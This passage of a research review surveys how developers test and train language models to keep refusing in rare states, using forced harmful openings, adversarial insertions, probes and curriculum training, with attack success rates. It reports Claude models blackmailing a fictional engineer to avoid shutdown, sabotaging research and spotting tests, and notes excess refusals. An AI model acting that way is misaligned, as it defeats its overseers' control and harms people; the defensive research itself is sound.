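Writing thousands of long conversations by hand is impractical, so developers increasingly have other models write them. Anthropic released two open-source tools for this in late 2025. Petri uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Bloom generates tests for a behavior the user specifies, then measures how often the behavior occurs and how severe it is.

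These tools are suited to testing states that arise through conversation or tool use, such as persona drift or a long task that goes wrong. They are probably less likely to find failures that depend on a high temperature, a glitch token or a broken chat template, because an auditing agent normally writes fluent messages in the correct format. A developer can set up those conditions separately and use the tool to supply the requests.

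Bloom measures rates on scenarios it generates, so its rates have the same limitation as RareTrap's. Realism is another concern. In January 2026, Anthropic updated Petri with 70 new scenarios and better measures to keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. In March, it described a way to measure how easily Petri's coding audits can be told apart from real use, and studied whether giving the auditor real deployment resources makes the audits more realistic.

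An audit that finds nothing is more convincing if the same method has found known problems in other models. Anthropic's AuditBench is a set of 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviors. A developer could apply the same idea to rare states by training a copy of a model to drop its refusals only after a repetition loop, then checking whether the audit detects the change.

### What internal measurements add

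A model's output often doesn't show why it complied with a harmful request. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, can test whether the model still registers the request as harmful. If so, the model registered the harm but didn't refuse. Otherwise, it may have misread the request, which calls for a different fix.

Other measurements are narrower. A model's position on the Assistant Axis indicates whether it has left its usual character. Outside verbatim loops, KL divergence from the base model shows where training still affects the model's predictions. Probes might also detect when the model suspects it is being tested but does not write this down. Beyond fixed probes, Anthropic has used Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about internal activity in ordinary language.

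All these tools can go off-distribution too. A probe trained on tidy prompts may give meaningless scores after 5,000 repeated tokens, and the developer could then learn nothing about the model from a low harm score. The developer can check for this with the matched requests. If the probe can't separate harmful from harmless requests inside the state, but the model still answers the harmless ones correctly, the developer should suspect the probe first and retrain it on examples from that state.

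## How to train for rare states

If a test shows that a model stops refusing in some rare state, the developer can try to train it in that state. Ordinary training seldom reaches that state, so the developer has to construct text that has already gone wrong and train the model on what should come next.

### Recovering from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues did this with 256 safety examples, each containing a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They showed the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, then trained it to write the refusal from that point. This is recovery training, and it minimizes

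0.2 × average of −log P(r | x, first k tokens of h) + 0.8 × average of −log P(y | z)

where z is a harmless instruction and y is the original model's own answer to it. The second term discourages changes to the model's ordinary answers. The first counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening.

In half the cases k was zero, which gave the model practice at refusing from the start. In the other half, k was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. These examples read strangely, because the harmful answer breaks off mid-sentence and a refusal follows.

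The researchers applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had ordinary safety training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 forced harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| String found by a search algorithm, added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
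| Varied sampling settings, second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The results for sampling settings are the most encouraging for rare states, because the training examples involved only forced text. The training probably carried over because an unusual setting causes harm mainly by producing a bad first few words, and the model had learned to recover from those.

Recovery training gives limited protection. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this training on harmful openings of 500 tokens, five times the longest that Qi and colleagues used in training. The model refused 47–61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request, succeeded 94% of the time with recovery training and 92% without it, so the training made no useful difference against that attack.

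Recovery training also wore off easily. Another 50 steps of training on harmless instructions cut the Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 forced tokens from 90% to 10%. Developers and their customers often fine-tune models in this way, so they would have to repeat the recovery training or at least test whether the model still refuses.

### Training on the worst of several states

A harmful passage can also appear in the middle of a refusal, which recovery training from openings does not cover. Lyu and colleagues adapted adversarial training, in which a model practices on the cases it currently handles worst. For each example, their method works as follows:

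1. It cuts a refusal at 32 random points and adds the same 50-token harmful passage at each, giving 32 unfinished responses.
2. It scores each one by

   margin = H − R

   where H is the average log probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer, and R is the same average for the likeliest of four short refusals.
3. It selects the response with the largest margin and trains the model to write the original refusal from there.

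Suppose that after one cut the model gives each harmful token a probability of 60% and each token of the best refusal 15%. The margin is ln(0.60 / 0.15), or about 1.4. If the probabilities after another cut are 30% and 45%, the margin is about −0.4. The method would train on the first cut.

Ordinary instructions were given half of the weight in training to preserve the model's other abilities. The table compares three ways of further training Llama-2-7B-Chat by how often attacks succeeded with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

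| Further training | Mid-refusal, 25 | Mid-refusal, 100 | Opening, 25 | Opening, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst of 32 insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Adding more ordinary refusals barely helped, which is good evidence that the kind of example matters more than the quantity. The adversarial version was far better than recovery training against passages in the middle of a refusal and about as good against harmful openings. On Gemma-2-9b-it, however, it was worse against openings at every length tested. With 100 forced tokens, the attack succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after recovery training.

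Both methods used passages of exactly 50 tokens in this experiment, and both protected less well against longer openings. Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the length, as Qi and colleagues did. The experiment's scoring may overstate the protection because it counts only refusal phrases, which the training teaches the model to write. A model could pass by apologizing and then continuing with the harmful answer.

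The method did generalize to some other attacks. On 200 harmful requests, the success rate of attack strings found by a search algorithm fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The method requires extra computation, since scoring 32 responses against one harmful continuation and four refusals takes 160 calculations for each training example.

### Suppressing harmful text by changing the order of training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reaches later tokens without any broken responses. It uses ordinary preference pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request, and direct preference optimization. Only the order of the examples and the reference model change:

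1. Before training, the model answers every request. The researchers convert its answer and the two replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compute

   margin = similarity to the safe reply − similarity to the unsafe reply

2. They sort the pairs from the largest margin, which they treat as easiest, to the smallest, and divide them into three stages.
3. Within each stage, the model first trains on the easier pairs, and harder ones join at a gradually slowing rate.
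4. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference model for the next.

The researchers measured depth by calculating how much training had lowered the log probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard preference training, enough to make a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the curriculum, enough to make it about 8,000 times less likely.

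The effect on behavior was smaller than one might expect from those numbers. A model trained to suppress the particular words of one unsafe reply can still write a different one. Forced harmful openings still succeeded 29.1% of the time with LLaMA-3-8B, down from 41.6% with standard training, and 23.5% of the time with Qwen3-8B, down from 60.0%.

Resetting the reference model also loosens the limit on how far the model can move, which could account for some of the extra suppression, but it doesn't explain most of the safety gain. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, standard training left an average harmful response rate of 23.5%. An earlier method that also resets the reference, but shuffles the pairs within each stage, lowered the rate to about 19%, and the full curriculum lowered it to 9.9%.

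The main experiments started from models whose built-in safety training had been removed. The curriculum also maintained or slightly improved safety in the original models, which already refused most harmful requests.

### Bringing a refusal back during generation

*Any-Depth Alignment* uses the assistant header, the part of the chat template that opens the assistant's turn, without changing the model's weights. The header normally appears just before the start of a reply, where safety training has most of its effect.

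The researchers inserted the header at different points in harmful and harmless responses and recorded the model's internal state there. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the responses got longer, the two kinds became easier to tell apart from the state at the header but harder to tell apart from the state at the last ordinary token. Across several model families, a simple classifier given the state at the header was over 99.5% accurate.

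The method comes in two versions:

- **Rethinking.** At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the response, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues.
- **Probing.** The software adds the header in the same way, but a classifier reads the model's internal state and decides whether to stop. The model doesn't have to write anything extra.

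After 500 forced harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time. Rethinking raised its refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and probing raised it to at least 99.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens, but rethinking raised its refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500.

This is strong evidence that a model can retain information about harm after it stops acting on that information. The probe alone would be weaker evidence, because the researchers trained it on 30,000 labeled conversations, and a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Rethinking needs no such training, so the refusal comes from the model's existing behavior. But the inserted header also makes the harmful text look like a finished turn and puts the model at the start of a new one. The method therefore repeatedly returns the model to the position where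 safety training already works, without making that training deeper.

Rethinking worked less well on a DeepSeek model that was generally weaker at refusing, but the probe remained nearly perfect. Further training also weakened the probe much less than it weakened the effects of recovery training. After 1,000 training steps on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful responses at a depth of 100 tokens.

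Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the response is. The user may still see some harmful text before the next check, and someone running an open model can turn the checks off.

### Does broader training reach states nobody listed?

Developers cannot create examples of every rare state, so they also need training that carries over to situations it did not include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied such training in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of the harmlessness data for Claude 4 were chats without tools, and the resulting models sometimes behaved badly as agents, for example by blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

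The researchers think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training covers a situation too thinly, which is close to the strong form of the worry about rare states. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so leaving the Claude character can't fully explain the misbehavior.

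Researchers trained Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | about 3% |
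| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data contained only ordinary chats and no tools, but worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in a separate automated audit, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in such audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. In a final step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and leaving out this step raised the rate to 19%.

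In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, then gave it general chat training. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. In related runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to harmful chat requests also made reinforcement learning reduce misbehavior faster.

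OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is much less encouraging. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training of a chat or reasoning model. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. It midtrained the first on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action and the second on the same number about AIs that choose a bad one. The third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

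On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples scored highest and the one trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. On most chat tests, those two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without the extra documents. This suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than which action the AI in them chose. On one chat benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On agent tests, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

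The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's documents were scenarios with a good or bad choice, whereas Anthropic's described a specific character and explained its values. Anthropic also followed its documents with chat training in which the model took on that character, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. On blackmail, the scenario both teams tested, OpenAI's good examples did help. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that teaching a model the content of its guidelines improves how it generalizes from later alignment training, which supports the idea that the two stages work together.

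Even so, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment rather than a measured rate. But it comes from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later, so it is a good reason not to assume that the earlier success extends to every situation.

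Failures may be easier to fix broadly when they can be measured well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to fix ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with multi-turn conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But the agents could repeatedly test their ideas against public benchmarks, and a developer would first have to build such a benchmark for behavior after a loop or a glitch token.

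All of this evidence concerns new situations described in fluent text, as does the curriculum's success with unfamiliar topics. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of its training requests, yet it cut harmful answers on those topics from 24.2% to 3.8%. None of these studies tested whether safety training carries over when the form of the text changes rather than its topic, as in a page of repeated fragments.

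### Excess refusals, lost fluency and spoiled tests

Training a model to stop in more situations can make it stop when it shouldn't. The evidence on recovery training is mixed. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that recovery training substantially increases wrong refusals, often to double-digit rates. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the recovery-trained Gemma model refused 12.8%, slightly less than the original's 14.0%. The increase appeared in Llama 2. The probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest responses, but this figure leaves out refusals that the model would have made anyway.

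The curriculum kept wrong refusals at or near zero, whereas safety training at several depths had made recurrent-depth models refuse many harmless requests. Any recovery set should therefore include harmless requests in the same rare state, paired with useful answers.

Loss of fluency is harder to detect. Recovery training lowered Llama 2's win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the model has learned to break off mid-sentence when a text turns harmful, so it might do the same in a crime novel or a medical report, and this kind of test could miss that. The curriculum slightly reduced writing quality in one model, Yi-1.5-9B, until the researchers shortened each stage from five passes through the data to four.

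Training on cases that resemble a test can also make the test a poor guide to the model's general behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

### Applying these methods to loops and gibberish

The training methods and Any-Depth Alignment have so far faced mostly fluent harmful text and deliberate attacks.

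| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Recovery training | Forced openings, attack strings, rewritten requests, sampling settings |
| Worst of 32 insertions | Forced openings, passages inserted mid-refusal, attack strings, rewritten requests |
| Curriculum | Forced openings, attack strings, rewritten requests, unfamiliar topics |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Forced openings of up to 2,500 tokens, attack strings, rewritten requests, further training |
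| Advice and constitution data | Ethical dilemmas for agents, automated audits |

None of these experiments used loops, glitch tokens or gibberish that a model had written itself. The attack strings come closest, because they often look like nonsense, but an algorithm chose them to make the model comply.

Most other methods that address rare states directly work by preventing or correcting them. The attention-sink patch targets repeated words, Antidoom targets loops, and a length limit cuts off repeated refusals. GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens before the model processes them, which reduced unsafe answers. Refusal-gated decoding preserves refusals at high temperatures, and activation capping limits persona drift.

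Developers could make fairly small changes to recovery training so that it also covers loops. They would collect loops that the model produced itself, cut them off after different numbers of repetitions, and add a harmful or harmless request. The model would learn to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. In other examples, the request would come before the loop, and the model would learn to stop repeating itself and to say so if it has no answer.

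As in the original method, the loss should include only the recovery tokens. This is especially important for loops, because Pipis and colleagues found that even a little repetition in the training data can make loops harder to leave.

The developer should also keep at least one rare state out of training. For example, the developer could train a model on loops and glitch tokens, then test it on harmful requests that follow gibberish produced at a high temperature. If the model refused more often than it did before the training and still answered harmless requests just as well, the training would have generalized to a kind of degenerate text that it did not include.
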